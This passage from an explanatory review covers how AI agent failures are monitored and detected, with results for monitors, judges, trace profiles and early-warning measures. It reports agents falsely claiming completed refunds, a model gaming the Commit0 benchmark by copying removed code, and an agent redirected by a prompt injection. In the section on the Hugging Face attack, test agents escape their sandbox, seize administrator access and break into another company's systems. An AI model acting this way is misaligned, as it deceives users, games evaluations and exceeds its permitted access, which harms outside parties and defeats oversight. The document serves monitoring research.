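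Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with a Mahalanobis distance that judges each step separately, using 1,002 injected failures, some of which seem to come from a simulator. The accumulating monitor detected more failures, and its advantage grew with the number of steps left in the run after the failure began, from 9 percentage points with at most three steps left to 14 with four to eight and 40 with nine or more. On two datasets with short runs, however, a Mahalanobis detector ranked runs better, with AUROCs of 0.848 against 0.777 and 0.665 against 0.556. Of the 1,002 failures, both methods caught 372, only the accumulating monitor caught 273, only the Mahalanobis distance caught 57, and both missed 300.

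The choice of forecasting network mattered less than keeping a separate sum for each group of features and using the largest. When Dubey added this to a more conventional network, it outperformed the original, although it took 68 seconds to train instead of 1.7.

### Which failures change an agent's behaviour?

How well the monitor worked depended mainly on the type of failure. The table gives the range of detection rates across nine datasets of live runs, some of which did not contain every type.

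| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 0.48–1.00 |
| Tool errors lead to further errors | 0.17–1.00 |
| The agent abruptly switches to another goal | 0.66–0.86 on four of five datasets |
| A tool returns garbled data | 0.05–0.50 |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0.00–0.20 |

A loop or a chain of errors changes the actions that the features describe. But an agent that receives the wrong document can read and summarise it in the usual number of steps, so the features barely change. Slow drift from the goal is also hard to detect, because each step seems to follow naturally from the one before. All the monitors that score surprise step by step missed it.

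Dubey added nine features that describe what the tools return, in order to catch faulty content. They include how little a result has in common with the query, whether structured data is well formed, and whether the text contains odd characters. Detection of content failures rose from 0.27 to 0.58 across 313 runs, and detection of behavioural failures from 0.74 to 0.79. Detection of garbled data alone reached 0.90. On some agent frameworks, the new features made no difference because the injected fault had not changed the text of the result.

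The gain may look larger than it would be at an equal number of false alarms. The new features caught 96 more content failures and 27 more behavioural ones. They lost none of the failures already caught because they ran as a second detector with its own threshold, which can add alarms, including false ones, but can't remove any. When the new and old features shared one false-alarm budget, content detection rose to 0.45 instead of 0.58, and behavioural detection fell from 0.74 to 0.73.

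The four measures of the model's uncertainty did not improve the monitor. Removing them changed its AUROC by 0.000 in four datasets, so companies whose model provider doesn't disclose word probabilities lose nothing by leaving them out. Access to the tools' results is far more useful.

### The same monitor on another agent

A monitor that works on one agent can do little better than guessing on another. Dubey fitted a monitor to healthy runs of a Qwen model and tested it on a Llama model with matching tasks, tools and injected failures. The AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor flagged 75% of the healthy Llama runs. Refitting it to healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The Llama failures were detectable, but the original monitor flagged ordinary Llama behaviour because it differed from Qwen's. A separate monitor fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.794.

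Results on other researchers' data were mixed. Dubey tested the monitor on 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs from AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs by teams of agents. Its AUROC was 0.745, but with false alarms limited to 5% of healthy runs, it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging one run in 20 at random would. This was because the highest-scoring 5% of healthy runs scored above almost all the failures.

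Short runs explain much of this. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the failure's onset, which left the running sum little time to grow. Only 53 of the 771 failed runs had nine or more steps left after onset, and the monitor caught about half of those. The alarms would be almost useless, but an operator could still use the ranking to decide which runs to read first.

On ATBench, another outside collection, the monitor detected 31% of the unsafe runs, with an AUROC of 0.779. It caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of the runs in which an agent gave inaccurate information.

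### Why a plausible wrong number leaves no trace

Suppose a customer of the shop is owed a refund of $64, and the agent pays $46. The agent looks up the order once, calls the refund tool once, receives a normal status and sends a message of the usual length. A correct run would use the same tools in the same number of steps, with the same timing and almost the same text. No detector that relies on these features can tell the two runs apart, however much data it was trained on.

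Features that describe content don't help much, because a mistaken $46 refund looks as ordinary as the correct $64 one. Detecting the error requires comparing the amount with another record. If the order tool returned $64 and the agent misread it, the tool's result is enough to reveal the error. If the tool returned $46 because the order database was wrong, only an outside source such as the payment record can reveal it. Bajaj describes this as structural blindness.

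Some failures that arose without deliberate injection left no clear trace. Dubey collected 30 runs without injected failures, using a setting that made the model's output more random than usual, and 11 of them failed. In seven the agent stopped without an answer, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed in material that its search had not returned. The behavioural monitors caught only one of the three invented counts. They also tended to score the failed runs as more normal than the healthy ones, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42. A baseline built at the same randomness setting still flagged 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that results on injected failures overstate how well the monitors work.

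Dubey caught all seven runs without an answer, with no false alarms, using five lines of code that check whether the final step is empty or just a tool call.

### Checks that recompute the answer

In tasks where the agent had to report a total, Dubey recomputed the total from the tool results in that run. This check caught 60% of the failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the behavioural monitor caught 54% of the failures and flagged 11 of the healthy runs (17%). If 5% of runs failed in normal use, about 14% of the runs flagged by a monitor with those rates would be failures.

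Adding a check that the agent had made every call the task required raised detection to 96%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so 120 later runs with new tasks were a fairer test. In those later runs, the checks caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. There were no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%.

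The comparison favours the checks because each task has a total that software can recompute and a known list of required calls. A request such as "Find me a gift for my father" has neither. The checks also use the tools' output without verifying it, so they would confirm a total based on a wrong price. Checks also miss faults that nobody anticipated, as Wu's incidents showed. Checks make sense wherever a task has a verifiable answer, and anomaly detection makes sense for the rest.

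A failed check can also help to repair the run. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. Of these runs, 45% then succeeded, compared with 16% when the agent tried again without a hint. The success rate across all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%. Retrying rarely helps if the tool is broken, because the agent gets the same bad result again.

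### What a judge catches and misses

A language model acting as judge can read a run and notice that the agent is working on the wrong task. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role, and it detected 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had switched goals, but only 18% of those in which the agent had received corrupted material. The behavioural monitor complements the judge because it caught all the corrupted cases in this dataset, although it did poorly on wrong documents elsewhere.

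Calling a judge at every step is expensive, so an operator might call it only when the monitor's score is high. In Dubey's simulation, this took 8% as many calls and kept 82% of the detections, assuming the judge catches 90% of failures. With the judge's measured rates, it kept only 43% of the detections.

Judges have particular trouble with agents that falsely claim success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells the customer it has changed the reservation and refunded $686, although the database contains no record of either. Of 1,730 failures on τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 616 were false claims of this kind. Advani tried five judge models with five sets of instructions, and also gave judges the full task specification, but no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. The judges tended to rate runs with a confident closing message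 as successes, and runs with false claims also contain such messages. In the test by Naagarajan and Streif, a judge labelled 99% of all runs as failures and ranked them no better than chance.

These judges were not the strongest models of 2026, and newer ones may do better. A judge that sees only the conversation would still lack the decisive evidence, which is in the database. Simple classifiers that count words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks they had not seen, but they were trained on labelled failures.

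False alarms are another problem. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), common safety monitors for agents raise between 39% and 58% of their alarms on safe runs.

### Profiles of normal tool use

The order of an agent's tool calls contains information that a count of steps discards. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns this order from normal runs. One of its test agents, which directs patients to the right hospital department, normally records the symptoms, analyses them and then contacts one or more departments. TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels and splits each run into short sequences that follow those levels. It flags a run if any of these sequences did not appear in the normal runs.

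A run can also follow a familiar sequence for the wrong reason, for instance by sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. A language model therefore summarises the conditions under which each sequence normally occurs and checks whether a new run meets them.

The benchmark has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, the hospital agent and one that handles purchase requests. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal hospital runs, compared with 78% for the same model without the profiles. The published scores imply that TraceAegis falsely flagged about 10 of 300 normal runs with DeepSeek-V3 and about 108 of 300 with the smaller model Gemma 3, so the false-alarm rate depends strongly on which model checks the conditions.

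In a security exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 deliberately altered runs. In one of these, an instruction hidden in a file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the exercise. TraceAegis would also flag a legitimate run that used tools in a new order, so an agent that often finds new ways to work would cause many false alarms.

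Another approach compares the plan with the task. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a neural network on 5,752 normal plans to recognise whether the steps fit the task and form a coherent sequence. For the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three unsuitable steps into normal plans, such as closing the music app in the middle of a search for new songs. The network reached an F1 of 0.92 and took 32 milliseconds per plan, while the best judge reached 0.95 but took about 600 milliseconds. Judges are evidently better at spotting an unsuitable step than a false claim of success.

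An isolation forest on the same plans reached an F1 of only 0.53. Its input was the average of the steps' text embeddings, which hides one odd step among several normal ones. Its precision was 0.43, slightly worse than flagging every plan. The isolation forest in the IBM study did much better with counts of steps and tools, so the features made more difference than the method.

The test of Trajectory Guard has two weaknesses. First, every insertion lengthens the plan, so the network may have learned partly to flag long plans. Second, the network caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but those contained no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

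### Training on failed runs

Teams that know how past runs ended can train a detector on failures as well as successes. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with more than 62,000 runs from four benchmarks. After every step, a small neural network re-estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. The only label it needs for each training run is the final outcome, so nobody has to mark the step where the run went wrong.

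With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Its actual false-alarm rates were roughly 7% to 13%. If 5% of runs failed in normal use and the detector flagged 10% of the healthy ones, about 23% to 33% of the runs it flagged would be failures. DeepLog and LogBERT, two neural networks trained only on successful runs, caught 8% to 56% of failures. A PCA detector, also trained on successful runs, caught every failure on three benchmarks, but only shortly before the runs ended.

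Labelled outcomes therefore help, but the test was also favourable, because every task in the test data had appeared in the training data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on new tasks or agents. Dubey's transfer test suggests that performance would drop in those cases.

An agent can also break rules and still complete its task. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs of a retail agent against five rules and found violations in 21 of them. In some, the agent had tried to change an order whose status no longer allowed it. A detector that treats every successful run as healthy would learn such violations as normal.

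### Unusual behaviour without alarms

Some monitoring tools show people unusual behaviour and leave the verdict to them. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks. A language model first describes each action in general terms, so that searching for a function in one program looks like searching for a function in another. Software then places similar descriptions close together on a map. For group $g$ and a point $p$ on the map, it calculates

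$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of the group's actions at that point and $K$ is the number of groups. A high value means that one group does something much more often than the others, and a reviewer can click on the actions there to read them.

This method uncovered a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed. One model stood out because it often looked through the project's history, where it found the original code and copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four others lost about 12 points each. A judge might well have missed the copying. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, and it described the action as "a routine investigation step" until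 they told it what to look for.

In three tests, a reviewer who followed Hodoscope's suggested order reached the first confirmed case of misbehaviour within about four actions on average. Reading actions at random took 6 to 23 times as long. These figures assume that the reviewer is already looking at the right group, but in practice a reviewer might not know which group that is.

Hodoscope raises no alarms, so it has no false-alarm rate, but reviewers still spend time on harmless differences, such as a model's preference for a certain way of debugging. It needs at least two groups to compare, and it is less effective when all groups misbehave equally, a weakness it shares with the comparison of wind turbines. A single bad run among thousands may not form a visible cluster.

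Reviewers can pass their findings on to a judge. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to judges' instructions, the AUROC of a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, rose from 0.619 to 0.684. The AUROC of a much stronger judge fell from 0.967 to 0.926, possibly because the examples drew its attention away from other kinds of cheating.

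## Do the alarms come early enough to be warnings?

A failure counts as caught in the recall figure even if the alarm sounds after the damage is done. Whether an alarm leaves enough time to act depends on several delays between the fault and the harm.

### How the delays add up

Suppose the shop's copy of the order database stops updating at 9:10 a.m. Hardly anyone asks about an order within half an hour of placing it, so the agent's searches only start coming back empty at 9:40. From then on, tasks take an average of 5.5 steps instead of 4.0, which puts the average for a full hour of these tasks six spreads above the median. The detector flags hourly windows more than three spreads above the median and sends an alert after two flagged windows in a row.

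| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | The fault begins |
| 9:40 | The agent's behaviour changes |
| 10:00 | A window closes at +2, because only 20 of its 60 minutes are abnormal |
| 11:00 | The next window closes at +6, the first flag |
| 12:00 | Another window closes at +6, and the alert goes out |
| 12:40 | An engineer has found the cause and stopped the agent |

The alert comes 2 hours and 20 minutes after the behaviour changed. Apart from chance variation, the delay with these settings is between 1.5 and 2.5 hours, because a window must be abnormal for at least half its length to exceed the limit, and the rule then requires a second such window. Ten-minute windows would cut the delay to roughly 20 minutes but cause more false alarms.

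The lead time depends on which harm the shop wants to prevent. Suppose the agent reorders goods for customers whose orders it can't find, and the warehouse ships the duplicates at 2 p.m. An alarm at noon gives two hours of lead time, and the engineer needs only 40 minutes to stop the agent. If the van left at 12:30, the lead time would be 30 minutes, and the duplicates would be gone before the engineer could stop the agent. For the customer who got no answer at 9:40 a.m., the alarm came 2 hours and 20 minutes after the harm.

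If a response takes time $r$, a useful measure is therefore the share of all failures that raise an alarm at least that long before the harm:

$$W(r)=\frac{\text{failures with }t_{\text{harm}}-t_{\text{alarm}}\ge r}{\text{all failures}}.$$

Recall has the same denominator but sets no condition on time, so a detector can have a recall of 1 while $W(r)$ is 0.

### A test on repetition loops

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, measured how often alarms on language models precede the failure. They studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its token limit, set here at 4,096. Three small open models (Apertus, Llama and Mistral) each wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. The main test set contained 715 loops, which occurred in 3.2% of Apertus's responses, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's.

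The onset is the first token of the first loop, although a reader can't yet tell that the passage will repeat. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked the onsets, and human reviewers checked them in the test data. The reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, depending on the model, but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of those they confirmed. For ten of Apertus's 139 confirmed loops, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. Without the correction, alarms in the middle of those loops could have counted as warnings.

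For each detector, the researchers used separate data to choose a threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy responses raise an alarm. They then calculated four main measures:

- The *detection rate* is the share of looping responses that raise an alarm at any point, which is the same as recall.
- The *early-warning rate* is the share of detected loops whose first alarm precedes the onset.
- The *lead* is the median distance in tokens between the first alarm and the onset, again over detected loops only. It is positive here when the alarm comes first, whereas the paper uses the opposite sign.
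- *Warning coverage* is the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the detector flags.

The simplest detector flags the last token of any response that reaches the token limit. It detected every loop, with an AUROC of about 0.999 and almost no false alarms, but it never gave a warning because it raises an alarm only at the limit. Its median alarm came about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop began.

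AUROC can't show whether alarms come early enough because it depends only on the highest score in each response, not on when that score occurs. De Negri and colleagues altered the scores of three real detectors on Apertus in two ways that gave the same AUROC. When they shuffled the scores within each response, about 95% of first alarms preceded the onset. When they removed every score except the highest, only 1% to 2% did.

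### Could random alarms do as well?

A detector can also sound early by luck. As a comparison, De Negri and colleagues calculated what would happen if software flagged each token at random with a small probability $q$. They chose $q$ so that random alarms would use up the same budget of false alarms, $\beta=5\%$. For a set $\mathcal H$ of healthy responses with lengths $T_r$, this means

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal H}\bigl(1-(1-q)^{T_r}\bigr)=\beta.$$

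The resulting $q$ is about one in 10,000. Random alarms would still detect about a third of the loops, because looping responses run to the token limit and so contain more tokens that might be flagged. For the same reason, random alarms have an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90. Some random alarms also fall before the onset of the loop by chance.

Some of the other detectors measure how much of the text repeats earlier text, and others measure how confident the model is in its next word. *Probes* calculate a score from the model's activations at each token. A frozen probe uses the activations as they are, while an adapted probe uses a copy of the model's layers that the researchers adjusted to make loops easier to predict. The table gives the early-warning rates.

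| Detector | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Token limit reached | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Count of a repeated phrase | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Share of repeated text (two versions) | 0.27–0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Model's confidence (two versions) | 0.11–0.13 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.05–0.08 |
| Frozen probe | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Adapted probe, same layer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
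| Adapted probe, best layer for warnings | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Only the probes' alarms came before most detected loops began, and only on two of the three models. The frozen probe's median lead was 172 tokens on Apertus and 137 on Llama, but on Mistral its median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop began. The researchers suspect that Mistral's activations may contain little or no sign of a loop until it begins. The confidence measures did worse than random alarms because a model becomes unusually confident only once it is repeating itself.

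High warning coverage can be misleading. On Apertus, adapting the probe at the same layer raised coverage from 19% to 52%, but raised the early-warning rate only from 0.66 to 0.70, because many of the new flags were in responses that already had an early alarm. The adapted probe also flagged 35% of the tokens before the 256-token stretch, compared with 6% for the frozen probe. Much of the added coverage therefore didn't indicate when the loop would start.

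Early warnings also come with false alarms. With the 5% false-alarm budget, the frozen probe flagged 5.6% of Apertus's healthy test responses. Only about 28% of the alarms raised before the text contained a loop were followed by one. With a 1% budget, the frozen probe still detected 97% of Llama's loops but gave advance warning of only 18% of those, and no probe gave advance warning of more than half the loops on any model.

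The frozen probes also gave fewer early warnings on prompts from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training. The early-warning rate fell to 0.20 on Llama and 0.12 on Mistral, although the probes still detected almost every loop. Part of the fall may be because the threshold was in effect stricter on these prompts, with false alarms in only about 0.3% of healthy responses.

### Why missed failures make a detector look faster

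The early-warning rate and the lead leave out failures that never raised an alarm. On Apertus, random alarms have an early-warning rate of 25% but detect only 32% of the loops, so they give advance warning of 8% of all loops. The frozen probe detected every loop, so its early-warning rate of 66% applies to all of them.

The paper concludes that no untrained detector warned much more often than random alarms. That is true among detected loops, but among all of Apertus's loops, the two measures of repeated text warned of about 27%, more than three times as many as random alarms would. The comparison among detected loops better tests whether an alarm's timing contains information about when a loop starts, but an operator who wants to know how many failures will come with a warning needs the figure for all loops.

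Leaving missed failures out of the average alarm time can make the better detector look slower. Suppose that ten agent runs of 20 steps each end in failure. One detector catches two obvious failures at step 4 and misses the rest, so its average alarm comes at step 4. A second detector catches the same two at step 4 and six more at step 14, so its average alarm comes at step 11.5. The first detector's average is earlier only because it misses the six failures that the second catches at step 14.

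### Which lessons hold for longer windows?

De Negri and colleagues scored single tokens within one response. At 50 tokens a second, a lead of 172 tokens lasts less than four seconds. Software could stop the response in that time, but a person couldn't. The measured rates are therefore weak evidence about hourly windows.

The comparison with random alarms still applies. If a detector flags 1% of healthy hourly windows at random, the chance that at least one flag falls in the 24 hours before a failure is $1-0.99^{24}$, or 21%. For the week before a failure, it is 82%. A detector with the same false-alarm rate that raised an alarm in the week before 80% of failures would therefore be no better than chance.

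The same check can be applied to the trial of M2AD in Amazon's warehouses, where it raised about one alarm per machine every two months. Random alarms at that rate would fall in the week before about one in ten repair orders. If the alarm rate was similar at both sites, M2AD did only modestly better than chance at one site, where it anticipated 17% of repair orders, and much better than chance at the other, where it anticipated 45%.

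The onset time also has to come from evidence other than the detector's own score. For the shop, that could be the time of the database copy's last successful update. The alarm time should be the moment the alert goes out, because the start of the flagged window can be hours earlier.

Another test by De Negri and colleagues resembles the two-window rule. They required 64 flagged tokens in a row before an alarm, and lowered the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%. The adapted probe's early-warning rate on Apertus fell only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67. An operator who adds a two-window rule can likewise set a lower limit for each window. In the shop's case, a limit slightly below +2 would have counted the window that closed at 10:00 and brought the alert forward to 11:00. But waiting for another hourly window takes an hour, compared with about a second for 63 more tokens.

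A feature can also be late because it depends on people who have already noticed the problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment. The model therefore seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. The shop's ratings and hand-overs similarly change only after the agent has disappointed a customer.

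### How early does a failing run show it?

No detector can give an early warning if the signs of failure appear only near the end of a conversation or run. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied where those signs appear in customer support, appointment booking, conversations about charity donations and two sets of agent tasks. After each failed conversation or run had ended, three language models rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns had an average rating of at least 4. The first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through, depending on the dataset.

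In a run of 20 steps, that leaves about three to eight steps for an alarm and a response. This is very little for a monitor that accumulates evidence, since Dubey's needed several steps after the onset. But the ratings were made with hindsight, so they don't show when a monitor could first have predicted the failure. Human raters found the same pattern in 50 conversations and runs, and their ratings correlated moderately to strongly with the language models' ratings.

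Baidya and colleagues then built a monitor that estimates the probability of eventual failure after every turn. It learns only from how past runs ended. A second component decides whether to alert at once or wait for more evidence. It tries to maximise

$$J_\alpha=E\bigl[\alpha R-(1-\alpha)C\bigr],$$

where $R$ is a reward for a correct verdict, $C$ is the cost of delay, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With a high $\alpha$, the monitor tends to wait longer and make fewer mistakes. An operator can change $\alpha$ without retraining, for instance to get earlier alerts for refunds than for product questions.

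This monitor had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and earliness on all five datasets. When delay was not penalised, its highest accuracy was between 78% and 94%. It did better overall than prompting a leading language model after every turn, and cost less than a thousandth as much per decision as GPT-5.2. A simple threshold on the same failure probability was almost as good on one set of agent tasks, but clearly worse on customer support.

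Baidya and colleagues average alert times only over runs that raised an alert, which has the weakness described above. They therefore also compared recall with earliness, and report that the improvement did not come from raising fewer alerts. They haven't tested the monitor on agents built on other models.

### A robot that decides before a human does

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector with a human observer. The task was to point a robot's camera at a pressure gauge and get a clear reading. Two neural networks predicted the next video frame, one trained on successful inspections and the other on known failures such as a hidden needle. If both networks flagged a clip as abnormal, the detector classified it as a new kind of problem, such as glare. The test used 135 clips, each about ten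 seconds long.

With six of the seven anomaly scores the researchers tried, the detector classified a clip before a human observer could see the outcome. The score they considered most reliable, based on errors in the predicted frame's internal representation, was on average 1.8 to 3.5 seconds ahead of the observer. At the threshold used for the timing test, it classified between 76% and 89% of clips correctly, depending on the type. The Mahalanobis distance was six to nine seconds ahead, though the researchers warn that it tended to overfit. The score based on the network's training loss was up to two seconds behind.

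These leads are less impressive when compared with chance. The Mahalanobis distance raised alarms about nine seconds before the observer on clips of successes and known failures, so the observer must have needed about that long to see the outcome. An alarm at a random moment in a ten-second clip would therefore come about four seconds before the observer on average. The most reliable score was about 3.5 seconds ahead on these clips, so its timing alone isn't evidence that it can predict outcomes. Its accuracy is better evidence that it responded to a real signal.

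On the actual robot, one classification took about three minutes, mostly because the video had to travel over a network to another computer. That is about 50 times the longest warning that the most reliable score gave. Ho and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for reading gauges but recommend running the detector on the robot for riskier tasks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected.

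On 19 July, a security monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that the agents could use. At that point nothing connected the requests with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

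The alert came eight days after the attack began, and making the connection to Hugging Face took another day. Unusual requests prompted the investigation, but investigators found the connection through stored files and another company's findings.

An earlier alert came on 27 June, when the company's security monitoring detected a scan of network ports. Responders traced it to agents in a security test that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The company took the compromised server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed the security tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different weakness.

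Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the June alert among the signs OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, enough time to stop the tests. But neither account gives the number of similar alerts that proved harmless, so it is hard to judge how clearly this one stood out at the time.

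## How is the picture of normal behaviour kept up to date?

Suppose the shop releases a better version of its agent, which checks each order more carefully and takes 4.8 steps per task instead of 4.0. Measured against the old baseline, a typical hour is now 3.2 spreads above the median, so a detector with a limit of 3 flags more than half of all hours. Updating the baseline with data from new hours stops these false alarms. But if an outdated order database had caused the same rise, the update would also stop the alarms about a real fault.

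### A moving average that follows the fault

The simplest adapting baseline is a moving average that gives each new window a weight of $\alpha$:

$$m_t=(1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}+\alpha x_t.$$

The detector compares each new value $x_t$ with the previous baseline $m_{t-1}$. Let $g_t$ be the gap between them. If a fault makes the feature rise by $d$ per window, each step adds $d$ to the gap, while the baseline closes a share $\alpha$ of it:

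$$g_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,g_t+d.$$

The gap stops growing when $\alpha g=d$, so it settles at $d/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a drift of 0.2 standard deviations per window, it settles at 2 standard deviations. After 50 windows the feature has moved by 10 standard deviations, but an alarm set for a gap of 3 never sounds. The alarm also misses any other drift slower than $3\alpha$ standard deviations per window.

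This calculation leaves out chance variation. If individual windows also vary by one standard deviation, about one in six will exceed the limit once the gap is 2. The operator would see scattered flags, and a two-window rule would suppress most of them. A drift of 0.05 per window is harder to notice. The gap settles at 0.5, so fewer than 1% of windows exceed the limit, yet after 200 windows the feature has moved by 10.

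A sudden fault raises an alarm only briefly. If the feature jumps by 6 standard deviations, the gap between it and the baseline shrinks by a tenth in each window and falls below 3 standard deviations after seven windows. If the shop repairs the fault after 24 hours, the baseline is 5.5 standard deviations too high, and the detector flags the first six healthy hours as abnormally low.

A smaller weight makes the baseline adapt more slowly. With $\alpha=0.02$, the drift of 0.2 passes the limit at the 18th window. But after a harmless jump of 6, false alarms continue for 35 windows instead of seven.

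### Keeping an older baseline

One remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline. A drift of 0.2 per window, measured against this baseline, passes a limit of 3 at the 16th window. But every harmless lasting change also raises alarms until someone replaces the baseline.

Software can reduce these alarms by comparing the two baselines. If windows are independent, a moving average with $\alpha=0.1$ varies by only about 0.23 standard deviations, so a difference of 1 standard deviation from the frozen baseline is strong evidence of drift. In the example, the difference passes 1 at the 12th window. The operator gets one message that the feature has moved and can decide whether to accept the new level.

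Another remedy is to leave the latest windows out of the baseline, as AlerTiger does with the three most recent days. Leaving out $k$ windows adds $kd$ to the gap, so with hourly windows and one day left out, the gap in the example rises from 2 to 6.8. False alarms after a harmless change also last a day longer, and a fault that lasts more than a day still enters the baseline.

Another option is for the detector to learn only from windows it hasn't flagged. This keeps out large faults, but the detector still learns a slow drift because it never flags it. It also keeps flagging a large harmless change, because it can't learn from the windows it has flagged.

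*CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) deals with harmless changes that the detector keeps flagging. It collects healthy windows from before release that the detector wrongly scored as abnormal. If a newly flagged window closely resembles one of these, CANDI treats it as a probable false alarm and learns from it. It trains only a small added module and leaves the original detector unchanged. On data from one server, AUROC was 0.648 without updates, 0.683 with an earlier method that learns only from unflagged windows, and 0.780 with CANDI. On data from a water-treatment testbed, CANDI and the earlier method were practically equal. If a real fault resembled one of the collected windows, CANDI would learn it as normal.

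### Retraining on a schedule or after a drift signal

Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024) compared retraining policies for anomaly detectors in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, before newer methods such as CANDI appeared. They used 67 hourly series of traffic to Yahoo's services, each lasting one to two months, and 17 series of measurements from Amazon cloud servers, taken every five minutes for 5 to 17 days. They trained detectors on the first half of each series and tested them on the second.

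Some detectors never changed after training. Others were scheduled for retraining every week on the Yahoo data and every day on the server data, using either the full history or only the most recent data. Another variant retrained a detector only when a separate drift test found that the data had changed. The table shows results for an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error is flagged as a possible anomaly.

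| Retraining policy | Yahoo: F1 | Precision | Recall | Servers: F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Scheduled, full history | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| After drift, full history | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Scheduled, recent data | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| After drift, recent data | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

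Scheduled retraining on recent data worked best, though more than half of the alarms were still false. Waiting for a drift signal avoided some retraining but lowered recall, perhaps because the drift test missed some changes. The best policy depends on the detector. Retraining on recent data lowered F1 on the Yahoo data from 0.25 to 0.19 for a detector that analyses the frequencies in a series, probably because that detector needs a long history.

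The researchers in the study knew which training points were anomalies and removed them before training the autoencoder. An operator usually can't do this, so training on a short history is risky. Suppose a fault has kept steps per task six spreads above the median for three days when the shop retrains its detector. If the shop uses the last six weeks of data, the fault makes up 7% of it and still scores about 5.4. If it uses only the last week, the fault makes up 43%, raises both the median and the MAD, and scores only about 1.4.

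### Is confirmed healthy data enough?

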